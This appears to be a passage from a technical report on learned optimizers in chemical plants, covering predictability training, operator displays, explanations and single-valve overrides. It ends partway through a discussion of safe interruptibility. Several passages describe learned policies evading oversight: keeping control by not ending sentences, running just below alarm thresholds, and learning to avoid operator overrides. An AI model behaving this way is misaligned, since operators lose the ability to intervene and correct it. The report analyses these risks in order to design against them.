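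Brandner and Lucia take this further in their recipe study, where the policy chose only 14 numbers. The simulated polymerization reactor has a jacket and an external heat exchanger to control the temperature. In each of the recipe's three phases, a slow PID controller sets target temperatures for both, and faster controllers keep them there. The policy chooses the numbers one at a time as the batch proceeds, including the total mass at which the first phase ends.

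Nonlinear MPC with an exact model of the reactor finished the batches fastest, followed by the learned recipes, the hand-tuned recipe, and the best policy that controlled the reactor directly. Learning leveled off within 40,000 iterations. If each iteration is one choice of a number, that is about 2,900 batches, which is far too many for a real plant but manageable on a simulator. The main reason to use the method is that it can learn from a simulator too complex for MPC to use in real time. Brandner and Lucia have not yet tried it on a real reactor.

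An operator watching such a batch can predict much of what the policy will do next, because the screen shows the target temperature and the condition that will end the phase. The gains are harder to follow, because the same deviation can cause a stronger response in one phase than in another. A continuous unit such as the column has no phases, but engineers could still limit the policy to moving one or two setpoints at fixed times.

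*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works on policies that people can understand from their form alone, including 20 with a hierarchy of policies, 12 with rules and 10 with decision trees. Other researchers leave the policy opaque and fit a readable imitation to it. This is riskier for takeover, because an operator could predict the imitation perfectly and still be wrong about how the policy will move the valves. Even a policy in a readable form can be hard to predict, since nobody can work through a tree with a thousand branches in their head.

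### Chess engines that share a game with a weaker player

An operator does not have to predict every move if the optimizer always leaves the plant in a state the operator can handle. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) trained and tested chess engines for a very similar skill. Their strong player was Leela, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. Their weak player was Maia, a network trained on human games to imitate the moves of people at a given rating. They mostly used the version that imitates players rated 1100, around the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

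In the first game, called tag team, each side has a strong and a weak player who cannot consult, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. In the second, hand and brain, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses the move. The researchers built three new strong players. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's judgment. Expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and picks the move with the best average result over all possible coin tosses. Its hand-and-brain version picks the piece type with the best average result over the moves Maia might make. Attuned is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

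The table shows each player's share of the points against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win. In the team games, both sides had Maia as the weak partner.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Engines that lost most of their one-on-one games to Leela beat it when both sides had a weak partner. Maia did badly in the strong role, so being weaker and more like the partner was not enough to win. Expector's own moves lowered its side's winning chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner's mistakes lowered that chance by only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

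Part of that gap came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. The second figure is the better guide for a plant, which has no opponent to trap.

The skill also transferred poorly to unfamiliar partners. With models of 23 individual human players as partners, Expector's median score fell to 53.3%, although it still clearly beat Leela with 18 of them. It lost with a score of 44% when its partner was a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which plays about as well as Maia but in a very different style. All the partners were programs rather than people.

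### Training with random handoffs

Two later studies used the same idea, called tandem training, on language models solving mathematics problems. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), West, Anderson and colleagues let a frozen weaker model write randomly chosen words of each solution. Before training, the stronger model used a special notation in 99% of its answers. Within 20 training updates it stopped using the notation, and its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still well above the weaker model's 24%. The same training without a partner left the notation at 99% but also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the simple learning algorithm caused the loss, not the partner.

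In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a more modern algorithm and harder problems. When the weaker model wrote every other step, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, while a model trained alone kept 94.3%. The two scored about the same solo. Jiao and colleagues also tried penalizing the strong model for departing from the weak one, much like penalizing a controller for departing from operators' habits. A light penalty made no difference to handoffs, and a heavy one lowered the solo score from 55.6% to 50.2%. If the same holds for plants, training with a stand-in for the operator should work better than training the policy to imitate the operator.

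For the column, the stand-in could be the program that waits eight minutes and then makes one move at a time. It would replace the policy at random moments in the simulator, sometimes just as a fault begins, and the policy's score would include what happened after the takeover. A policy that ran at 98 would then lose points for each fault that carried the variable to 101.2. It might learn to hold 96.8 instead, or to move back from 98 only when a disturbance was likely.

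Takeovers have to be much more frequent in training than in real life, or the policy will learn little from them. Engineers would therefore need to scale down the effect of takeovers on the score to match the real rate. Otherwise the policy would give up too much profit. The takeovers should also come at moments the policy cannot influence. Jiao and colleagues avoided handing over at the ends of sentences, because the model could then keep control by not ending its sentences. Similarly, if simulated takeovers came only after alarms, a plant policy could learn to keep the plant just below the alarm settings.

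The chess results also suggest that the stand-in has to act like the plant's own operators, not just be as slow as they are. That may be the hardest part, because Maia learned from tens of millions of games, while a plant may have only a few dozen recorded takeovers.

### Asking operators for the next move

Jiao and colleagues warn that success after a handoff does not prove that the weaker partner understood anything. Engineers should therefore measure predictability separately. The simplest way is to freeze a screen from the plant's record, with its recent trends, and ask operators which valve the optimizer will move next and whether it will go up, go down or stay put. Dragan and Srinivasa did something similar when they asked people to draw the path they expected.

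The score has to allow for the fact that the optimizer often does almost nothing. If A is the share of correct answers and A₀ is the share that someone would get by always answering "no change", a fair score is

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the optimizer leaves the valve alone in 70% of the states shown. An operator who gets 85% right scores 0.5, and one who gets 70% right scores zero. With 200 questions, the 85% is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Many of the questions should come from feed changes, upsets and the minutes before past takeovers, because a random sample would be mostly quiet hours.

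Operators' wrong predictions can also help engineers decide what to change. If most operators agree on a move and the optimizer makes a different one, engineers can investigate that state and perhaps retrain the policy. If operators disagree with each other, no policy could match them all, and the remedy is more likely to be operator training or an explanation on the display. Engineers can also test legibility by showing operators the last ten minutes of moves and asking which limit the optimizer is responding to. These tests don't prove that higher scores shorten takeovers, so a plant would have to compare the scores with takeover times on a simulator to find out.

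### What predictability costs

One objection to this training is that a learned optimizer is valuable because it does things operators wouldn't. At Yokkaichi, the optimizer worked two valves at once in ways that surprised the operators, and it used about 40% less steam than they had. Training it to behave as they expected might have reduced that saving.

How much precision a plant can give up for predictability depends on what sets its back-off. Suppose a more predictable optimizer lets the column's variable wander by 3 units instead of 2. With an eight-minute takeover, the setpoint can stay at 96.8, because the operator already needs a margin of 3.2. If operators can then take over in six minutes, the setpoint can rise to 97, worth about $67,000 a year if the optimizer's full 3-unit gain is worth $1 million. But if the margin must also cover faults that start at the top of a swing, the change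 loses money, because takeover would have to be two and a half minutes faster to offset the extra unit of wandering, and it is only two minutes faster.

The case for predictability is good where the time operators need to take over limits how high the setpoint can go, but weak for an optimizer whose profit comes from very tight control. Penalizing unpredictable moves only near the edge of the set of states from which operators can recover the plant may sacrifice less profit.

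The other objection is that operators may trust a controller because its moves look familiar. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion increased people's trust in a robot and how safe they felt near it. Both can increase even when the robot is wrong. An optimizer that moves smoothly and familiarly can still be following a failed sensor towards a limit, and an operator who has predicted its moves correctly for months may have stopped checking them.

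On the other hand, operators who know what move to expect should notice sooner when the optimizer does something odd, because a faulty move doesn't stand out if every move is a surprise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether operators ever see the optimizer fail. The next-move test could include some states in which the optimizer's move was a mistake, with a question about whether the operator would have let it go ahead.

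## What the operator's display should explain

An operator needs eight minutes to take over the column and spends half of that time working out what state the plant is in. A policy trained to be predictable shortens that step by preparing the operator beforehand, and a display can shorten it during the takeover, even if the optimizer has done something nobody expected. But most methods for explaining learned controllers were not designed for use during a takeover. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that computer scientists first developed them for the people who build AI systems, not the people who use them. An engineer approving a policy can study plots for a week, but an operator taking over has only a few minutes.

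### Five questions at takeover

The table lists what an operator needs to know when a takeover starts or looks likely, and where a display could get each answer.

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the optimizer aiming for? | Its current targets, and a breakdown of its training score into parts |
| Which limits are restricting it? | The distance to each limit, plus sensitivities or Shapley values showing which readings drive the current move |
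| What will it do next? | Response curves, or a run of the policy on a simulator |
| How much valve travel is left? | Valve positions and permitted ranges, which the DCS already holds |
| What happens if it stops now? | A simulator run with the optimizer switched off |

The last two questions are about the plant, and analyzing the neural network won't answer them. Designers could easily miss the fifth. A widely used model of what automation should disclose, summarized in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, has three levels, which cover the automation's goals and proposed actions, its reasons, and the projected outcome if the person follows its advice. An operator about to take over instead needs a projection of what the plant will do without the automation.

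### Sensitivities and response curves

The simplest way to explain a policy is to measure how strongly its move depends on each reading. Software changes one reading slightly, keeps the others fixed and records the change in the move:

sensitivity to reading j = |∂π(s)/∂sⱼ|

Here π(s) is the policy's move in state s and sⱼ is the reading. If raising the column variable's reading by 0.1 makes the optimizer cut the steam valve by a further 0.2 percentage points, the sensitivity is 2 points per unit. Averaging each reading's sensitivity over many states shows which readings the policy relies on most.

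The operator's display should keep the sign of the slope between each reading and the valve setting, because the absolute value hides whether a higher reading opens or closes the valve. The slope can also be zero just when a reading matters most. If a high temperature has already made the optimizer close a valve completely, one more degree changes nothing, so the temperature appears irrelevant even though it is the reason the valve is shut.

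Response curves avoid that problem by covering a range of readings. Bezold and colleagues used them, along with sensitivities and Shapley values, to examine policies they had trained for a factory's air compressors. One policy controlled a single compressor. Three others controlled all three of the factory's 30 kW machines, with forecasts of air demand 5, 15 or 25 seconds ahead. They fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The single compressor's output rose smoothly with demand, but with three compressors the output rose in jumps, much as it does when a conventional controller starts extra machines one at a time.

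An operator could use such a curve directly, because it shows the demand at which the next compressor will start. The curve is less practical on a unit with 24 important readings, where a curve for one reading holds only while the other 23 stay constant.

### Dividing a move among the readings

Shapley values explain a single move by dividing it among the readings. The method comes from game theory, where it shares a team's winnings among the players. It starts from a reference state and switches the readings one by one to their actual values, recording how the move changes each time. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order:

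φⱼ = Σ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [f(S and j) − f(S)]

The sum covers every group S of readings that leaves out reading j. There are n readings, and f(S) is the move when the readings in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values.

Suppose the column variable is at 99 and rising by 0.4 a minute. The reference is the normal state, steady at 98, where the optimizer leaves the steam alone. Its policy gives these moves:

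| Column variable | Rise per minute | Steam cut (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 98 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 5 |

Switching the level first adds 1 point to the cut, and the rise then adds 4. Switching the rise first adds 2, and the level then adds 3. On average, the level accounts for 2 points of the 5-point cut and the rise for 3. A display could show the operator that the optimizer is cutting steam mainly because the variable is rising.

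That answer depends on the reference. Suppose an engineer uses the old manual average of 95 as the reference. At that value, the optimizer would open the steam valve by 3 points if the variable were steady and by 1 if it were rising. The same calculation then attributes 5 points to the level and 3 to the rise, so the level appears to be the main reason. Neither answer is wrong, but an operator can't interpret either without knowing the reference. The best reference for a takeover screen is probably the unit's normal state at its present setpoint, with a label beside it.

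Calculating Shapley values exactly for 24 readings requires the policy's move for about 17 million combinations, so software usually approximates them. Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 random states as their reference and explained 120 others. Pressure ranked first in every configuration and the nearest demand forecast usually ranked second, which agreed with the sensitivities. The two methods disagreed about the policy with three compressors and a 15-second forecast, where Shapley values ranked the load on one compressor above the forecast and sensitivities ranked it below.

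The researchers also calculated Shapley values for a policy after only five rounds of training. For that policy, the load on the same compressor ranked first, ahead of pressure. They concluded that attributions mean little until a policy is competent. But the plot may well have described the bad policy correctly. The researchers could tell something was wrong only because they already knew that pressure should matter most.

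Their Shapley values explain the sum of all the compressors' outputs, which suits machines feeding one tank but would be a poor choice for a column. If an optimizer opens one valve by 5 points and closes another by 5, the sum doesn't change, so there is nothing to explain. A plant needs separate values for each valve.

### Trying a different move on a simulator

Researchers use "counterfactual" for two kinds of explanation. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, uses it for explanations that identify which part of the input would have to change for the policy to act differently. For the column, such an explanation might be that the optimizer would stop cutting steam if the variable fell to 98.3. Few papers on reinforcement learning offer this kind, though it shows an operator how close the optimizer is to changing its action.

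The other kind changes the move and simulates what the plant would do. TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues tested on four connected water tanks, offers three versions. A user can fix the pump voltages for a period, replace the policy with a simple rule, or ask for the same control in a more cautious or aggressive style. For the last version, the software adjusts each move with

new move = last new move + α·(policy's move − last new move)

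A factor α below 1 makes the control more cautious. If the steam valve is at 40% and the policy would move it to 36%, with an α of 0.3 it moves only to 38.8%.

In one run, a user asked why the controller did not hold the two pumps at 2.5 and 7.5 volts for 200 seconds. A simulation of those voltages showed one tank overshooting its target level and the other falling short. This justifies the controller's choice better than a list of the readings that influenced it, because it shows what would happen to the tanks.

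The policy resumed control after those 200 seconds. To find out what happens in a takeover, engineers would have to leave the policy off and simulate the controller that replaces it, which in most plants is a PID loop or MPC. TalkToAgent rejects requests for either because it is designed to write only simple rule-based controllers. It would be safer anyway to connect the plant's own fallback controller to the simulator than to have a language model write a copy.

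The same simulator can help answer the operator's first question. TalkToAgent uses a language model to split the policy's reward function into parts, such as the error in each tank and the effort of changing the pumps, then runs the policy forward and plots each part over time. At one moment, the plot showed the policy correcting the second tank first, despite the large change in pump voltage this required, and then balancing both tanks. For the column, a similar plot might show that the optimizer is using extra steam now to avoid a quality penalty later.

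### Asking a language model

TalkToAgent uses five language-model agents. The first reads the question and chooses a method, and another explains the resulting charts. The other three write code, check that it does what the user asked, and suggest corrections.

Kim and colleagues tested the first step on 90 questions they wrote themselves. The best model chose the right method for 97.5% of them with a few examples in the prompt and 96.6% without. The smallest model was right for 85.0% without examples. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one method could have handled.

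Writing replacement controllers was harder. Some programs crashed, and others ran but did not do what the user had requested. One was supposed to keep a pump at full power whenever a tank was below a given level, but it did not. The checking agent detected that error, and the correcting agent reduced the number of failures, but a plant would rely on one language model to detect another's mistakes.

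The charts and the text can both be wrong. Kim and colleagues corrected an error in their Shapley code after producing the main figures. They report that the conclusions did not change, but the faulty chart had looked plausible. The written answers also vary between runs. One user asked about doing the opposite of what the policy did, to stop the first tank's level from initially moving the wrong way. According to the main text, this helped the first tank at once but hurt the second. According to a sample answer in the supplement, it made the problem worse and destabilized both tanks. An operator would want to know which answer was correct before adjusting a pump.

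*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) uses a language model for a narrower task. Other software first extracts rules and importance scores from the controller and measures how accurately they reproduce its behavior. The language model then turns these rules and scores into a paragraph describing how the controller behaves overall, in one operating region or in a single state. Its summary of a pendulum controller described strong damping of the swing, with fine corrections near the balance point.

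A paragraph like that would be useful in training or at a shift handover. During an eight-minute takeover, the operator has only one minute to decide and act, and typing a question and judging the answer could easily take longer than that, so the screen should already show the answers most likely to matter.

### What happened when people used such displays

Bezold and colleagues inspected their own plots, and Kim and colleagues judged their own system's answers. Neither team tested its method with operators, so the results show that the methods produce sensible explanations of simulated controllers, but not that the explanations would help operators take over faster.

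Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, did test people, although with an AI adviser rather than a controller whose actions were explained. Forty-seven graduate students in chemical engineering handled faults on the simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them had procedures on screen, and one group also had a box that showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and listed what to do. A reinforcement-learning policy supplied exact settings for the controls, but the box showed a setting only if it fell within the reasonable range given by a separate model built on expert knowledge. Otherwise it showed the range.

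As in the experiment with 92 people on the same simulator, the group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster. It also followed the correct procedure more accurately, saw fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. The adviser group scored lower on situation awareness, both on a questionnaire and on questions asked during the run. Eye tracking showed that they looked mostly at the suggestions instead of the procedures. Abbas and colleagues warn of over-reliance, which is a reasonable inference from where people looked, but the experiment did not include wrong advice.

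The paper is inconsistent. Its abstract reports increased situation awareness, but its analysis finds lower awareness. The group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. The comparison uses scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were. Lower awareness is still believable, because people who follow instructions have less reason to work out what is happening. Participants who found the adviser easier to understand tended to have higher awareness scores. That might mean that explanations help, or just that people who understood the plant also understood the advice.

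Some of the trouble came from the layout. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants in the wider study of 92 people didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both the suggestions and the procedures, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An explanation panel that competes with the plant's existing procedures could take more of an operator's time than it saves.

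The best evidence from professionals comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-plant simulator. In the first two, the displays gave more information about the automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems, and some of it appeared beside the components on the crews' normal screens. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts.

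*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), reports that the extra information about components led to faster responses to upsets, better detection of abnormal readings and lower workload. In the second experiment, crews' awareness improved when spoken messages told them both what had failed and why. The third experiment, a cold start-up, found no clear benefit, and crews with the extra displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant less often.

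A learned optimizer moves individual valves, like a component controller, but coordinates them across a unit, like the procedure automation. The results favor putting information about the optimizer next to the valves and limits on the screens operators already use. They don't establish that a separate window caused the trouble in the third experiment, because the automation and the task were different too.

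Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve performance across 17 experiments, particularly when people supervised automation or judged its proposals. However, 12 of the experiments used people who were not experts in the job, and none took place in a chemical plant or refinery. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency made people faster, more accurate and more aware of the situation, but also more dependent on the automation. That dependence is worrying for an operator who may suddenly have to run the plant without the automation.

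Timing may matter as much as explanation. In an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, a more transparent display did not by itself increase trust, but voluntary handoffs helped people rely on the automation more appropriately. A plant display can make more takeovers voluntary by warning operators while they can still choose when to take over.

### A screen for the column

Suppose the feed to the column is slowly changing in a way that would raise the variable by 0.4 a minute. The optimizer cancels the rise by closing the steam valve half a point a minute, so the variable stays at 98 and its trend looks flat. The valve is now at 36%, and the optimizer may not close it below 30%. The screen could show this:

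| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Aim | Hold the column variable at 98 |
| Limits | Column variable 2 below its limit of 100; steam valve 6 points above its minimum |
| Next move | Close the steam valve from 36% to 33.5% over the next 5 minutes |
| Valve travel left | 12 minutes at the present rate |
| **If the optimizer stops now** | **Limit reached in 5 minutes; operator needs 8 minutes** |

The last line shows that the column is not safe to take over without preparation, although every reading on it is normal. A simulator calculates the 5 about once a minute. It starts from the present state, holds the steam valve fixed, lets the feed keep changing and counts the minutes until the variable reaches 100. If a conventional controller is ready to take over, the simulation should include it, and the variable may then never reach 100. The 8 should come from drills on this unit with its slower operators.

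The valve line gives a second deadline. If the optimizer keeps running, it can hold the variable for another 12 minutes, and the variable then needs 5 more to reach the limit. An operator who starts now therefore has 17 minutes, which is enough for a planned eight-minute takeover. The steam valve will have little travel left by then, so the operator might have to cut the feed instead. Stopping the optimizer abruptly would leave only 5 minutes, which is too short for the takeover.

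With the variable's normal swing of 2 and this disturbance, the number on such a display would move between 0 and 10 minutes. Averaging would steady it but hide the worst moments, so it may be better to show the current number and the lowest from the past half hour. Engineers also have to decide which disturbance to assume. If they always assumed a fault that raises the variable by 0.4 a minute, the screen would show about 5 against 8 on every quiet night, and operators would soon stop looking at it. It is better to simulate the actual disturbance and use the standard fault when choosing the setpoint.

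The exothermic reactor at 350 K runs away too fast for an operator to stop it, so the most useful thing the display can show is whether the backup cooling controller is ready.

### Explaining the policy but not the plant

The main objection to showing operators Shapley values or sensitivities is that they describe the policy's calculation, while the operator has to control the column. If a temperature sensor fails and reads 20 degrees high, the optimizer may cut the steam sharply. The display will correctly give the high temperature reading as the reason, even though the cut is wrong for the plant. An operator could easily take this as confirmation that the column is too hot.

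A correct attribution can also mislead operators about the policy. In the example above, the variable's rise accounted for 3 of the 5 points of steam cut. An operator might expect the cut to shrink by 3 points if the rise stopped, but it would shrink by 4, because the policy cuts steam by only 1 point when the variable is steady at 99. Readings that move together, such as pressure and boiling temperature in a column, cause more trouble because the Shapley calculation changes one and leaves the other at its reference value. Part of the credit then depends on how the policy behaves in states that cannot occur. If a safety filter has altered the move, the attribution explains the policy's original move rather than the one sent to the valve.

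Defenders of attributions can reply that an operator does need to know about the policy, at least while it is running. The failed sensor supports their case. If the display identifies one temperature as the cause of a large, unexpected cut, the operator knows which instrument to check first and may find the fault in one minute instead of four. The display could help by showing that temperature beside a second instrument's reading or an estimate from the other readings. Attributions also need no model of the plant, which is an advantage in unfamiliar states where the simulator is unreliable.

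Skraaning and colleagues distinguish full understanding of how automation works from "attainable comprehension", a simplified account people can use to judge its decisions. For a neural network controlling 13 valves, the simplified account is probably all an operator can have. It may be enough if the operator has a much fuller picture of the plant, which is a reason to show distances from limits, valve travel and the simulated stop most prominently. Attributions can be in a second layer that the operator opens to investigate a strange move.

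Engineers can check attributions before operators see them. They can set the reading the display names to its reference value and see whether the policy's move changes substantially. They can also feed the policy a false reading and see whether the display identifies it. Then they can run the next-move test with and without the explanation. An explanation that makes operators more confident but no better at predicting the policy's next move should not be displayed.

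The simulated stop needs checking too, since a wrong number there could be more dangerous than a misleading attribution. Engineers can vary the uncertain parts of the model and display the shortest resulting time. Every real stop of the optimizer gives them a measurement to compare with the forecast. If the screen showed 5 minutes and the variable covered the same distance in 3, operators should know that before the next shift relies on the forecast.

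## Overriding one variable while the optimizer keeps running

Operators often need to control one valve without switching off the optimizer. In a single-variable override, the operator fixes or moves one variable while the optimizer keeps controlling the rest. This takes seconds and keeps most of the optimizer's benefit. However, the optimizer chooses its valve moves to work together, so once an operator takes over one valve, the others may move the wrong way.

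### Why operators override single variables

A valve may stick, so the optimizer's small corrections do nothing until the valve suddenly jumps. An online analyser may drift, or someone in the field may ask for a steady flow while they change a filter. The operator can hold the valve at a fixed position, narrow the range the optimizer may use, or remove a doubtful measurement from its inputs.

A well-judged override can save a lot of trouble. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Dave Strobhar, a specialist in operator performance, recalls an operator whose overhead cooler had a broken fan belt. The operator realized that the advanced controller would cut the feed as the temperature rose, and adjusted it to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator, on the same type of unit, could say only that the controller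 had cut her feed.

Overrides accumulate. *Switching off*, by the control consultant Boder, describes a refinery optimizer that had been off for some time. Over the months, operators had tightened so many limits that it had almost no freedom left. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) examined two days of operation on a refinery column whose controller handles 47 variables. Operators had tightened one limit for 12 hours and then restored it. Two other tightened limits were still costing money and needed investigation.

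Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an intervention should end automatically after a set time or event, and that users should see clearly when the automation resumes. This would keep forgotten limits from staying in force. But a valve should not return to the optimizer automatically if someone may be working on it, so in a plant it would be safer for the timer to prompt the operator to renew or release the override.

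### Two valves and two targets

Suppose a unit has two valves, u1 and u2, and two variables that should stay on target, y1 and y2. All the numbers are deviations from normal:

y1 = u1 + 0.8·u2

y2 = 0.5·u1 + u2

A disturbance raises y1 by 4. With both valves free, the optimizer closes u1 by 6.67, which lowers y1 but also lowers y2 by 3.33. It opens u2 by 3.33 to bring y2 back. That raises y1 by 2.67, so u1 has to close by more than 4.

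Suppose the operator has fixed u1. Closing u2 by 5 would hold y1 but lower y2 by 5. A policy that has no information about the override still opens u2 by 3.33 to offset a cut in u1 that never happens. This raises y1 to 6.67, whereas leaving u2 alone would have kept it at 4.

| Situation | u1 | u2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valves free | −6.67 | +3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 fixed, policy unaware | 0 | +3.33 | +6.67 | +3.33 |
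| u1 fixed, u2 used to hold y1 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| u1 fixed, smallest total squared error | 0 | −1.95 | +2.44 | −1.95 |
| u1 limited to 3 either way, policy unaware | −3 | +3.33 | +3.67 | +1.83 |

Feedback does not necessarily correct the mistake. If the policy uses the new readings of 6.67 and 3.33 in the same equations, the calculated correction is to close u1 by another 6.67 and leave u2 where it is. The requested closure of u1 therefore grows by 6.67 at every step, while u2 stays wrong. If the software stores that request, u1 may slam shut when the operator releases it. To prevent this, engineers can make the stored request follow the valve's actual position.

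Fixing u2 instead would do less harm. A policy that doesn't account for the override would close u1 by 6.67 and leave y1 2.67 below target. Engineers can run this calculation for every valve and mark on the screen which ones operators should not fix while the optimizer controls the rest.

### How MPC adapts to a missing valve

An MPC solves its optimization problem again at every step, so it can handle an override as long as it receives the valve's status. It treats the fixed valve as a measured disturbance and optimizes with one variable fewer. One valve can't hold two outputs at their targets, so engineers decide in advance which output matters more. Many commercial packages let them rank the constraints, and the controller relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first when it can't satisfy them all. If y1 ranks first and may exceed its target by at most 1, the MPC closes u2 by 3.75, and y2 falls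 by 3.75.

If the operator instead removes a measurement, such as y2, an MPC no longer controls it. The smallest pair of moves that returns y1 to target closes u1 by 2.44 and u2 by 1.95, which lowers the real y2 by 3.17. The operator then needs another way to check y2, such as laboratory samples. Some packages temporarily replace a failed reading with the model's prediction, and switch the controller off if engineers have marked the measurement as critical.

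Operators may find the MPC's response baffling even when it is right. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* from a paper machine with two steam pressures and two moisture readings. When one steam pressure reached its limit, the MPC let the first moisture reading fall below target to bring the second closer to its target. An operator used to separate loops could see this as an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues warn that unexpected moves are more likely when variables drop out of a large controller, and that operators may switch off a controller they do not understand and leave it off for the rest of the shift. They recommend showing operators the controller's predictions and active limits, and consider splitting a large controller into smaller ones.

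### What a learned policy needs

Training fixes how a learned policy responds to each set of readings, so the policy does not solve the problem again when it loses control of a valve. Engineers therefore have to give it two more inputs per valve, a flag showing whether the policy controls the valve and the valve's actual position. They also have to freeze valves at random times and positions in the training simulator, so that the policy learns what to do when a flag changes.

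Random freezing without the flag can make the policy worse. Suppose u1 is frozen in a tenth of the training runs of the two-valve unit, and the policy chooses one correction from the first readings to minimize the average of y1² + y2². Its best choice is to close u1 by 4.54 and open u2 by 1.29. With both valves working, this leaves y1 0.49 above target and y2 0.98 below. With u1 frozen, y1 still reaches 5.03. The policy now performs worse in normal operation, and its response to the override still pushes y1 the wrong way.

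Experiments with simulated robots gave similar results. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weakened some of the joints of a two-legged robot walking on flat ground. A policy trained on a healthy robot scored 14.89, one trained with weakened joints scored 16.86, and one that also received an estimate of each joint's strength scored 52.14. The estimate came from the robot's last ten steps of movements and commands. In a cube-stacking task with a robot arm, training with weakened joints alone lowered the success rate slightly, from 12.2% to 11.1%, while adding the estimate raised it to 27.4%. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) also reports that a policy trained on random faults without labels did better on average than the ordinary policy but could do worse under particular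 faults.

A plant has an advantage over these robots because the DCS already has a valve's status and position when an operator fixes the valve in place. An estimator would still help with a valve that has stuck without anyone noticing.

How the policy uses the status also matters. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies for a simulated small aircraft whose rudder or ailerons could stick. For each surface, the policy received a flag showing whether it was stuck, and the stuck position. Some policies took these as ordinary inputs, while others used them to adjust the network's internal calculations. The second design was more robust, particularly when failures changed during flight in ways not covered in training. The result is relevant to plants because operators similarly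 fix and release valves during operation, though nobody has shown that it holds there.

For the 13 valves on the Kawasaki crude unit, there are 13 ways to freeze one, 78 ways to freeze two and 286 ways to freeze three. Engineers could train and test the policy with each valve and each pair frozen at a range of positions, and make the unit revert to conventional control automatically if operators freeze more than two.

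A learned controller for the cooling plants of two commercial buildings returns control to the buildings' existing control sequence when it has no safe action left, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that conflicting constraints sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. The researchers traced the conflicts and relaxed the constraints with the help of cooling specialists. An operator who narrows one valve range after another could create the same situation. The optimizer should then revert to the existing control sequence, because loosening the limits automatically could undo something the operator did for a good reason.

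### Learning from overrides

A policy can counteract an override even if it no longer learns. Suppose an operator wants more margin in the column and fixes the steam valve at a lower opening, so the controlled variable falls from 98 to 96. If the policy's target is still 98, it will respond to the fall as a disturbance and use another valve to raise the variable again. The operator should lower the optimizer's target instead.

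A policy that keeps learning while it runs the plant, or that engineers retrain on plant records, can also learn to avoid overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Fetching therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

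The same could happen in the column. Suppose the policy earns a point an hour for each unit above 95. If operators pull the variable from 98 back to 95 half the time, the policy averages 1.5 points an hour. If they don't intervene at 97, it can earn 2 by holding the variable there.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They compared two algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the long-run score from making move a in state s. After each step, both shift the estimate towards a new value:

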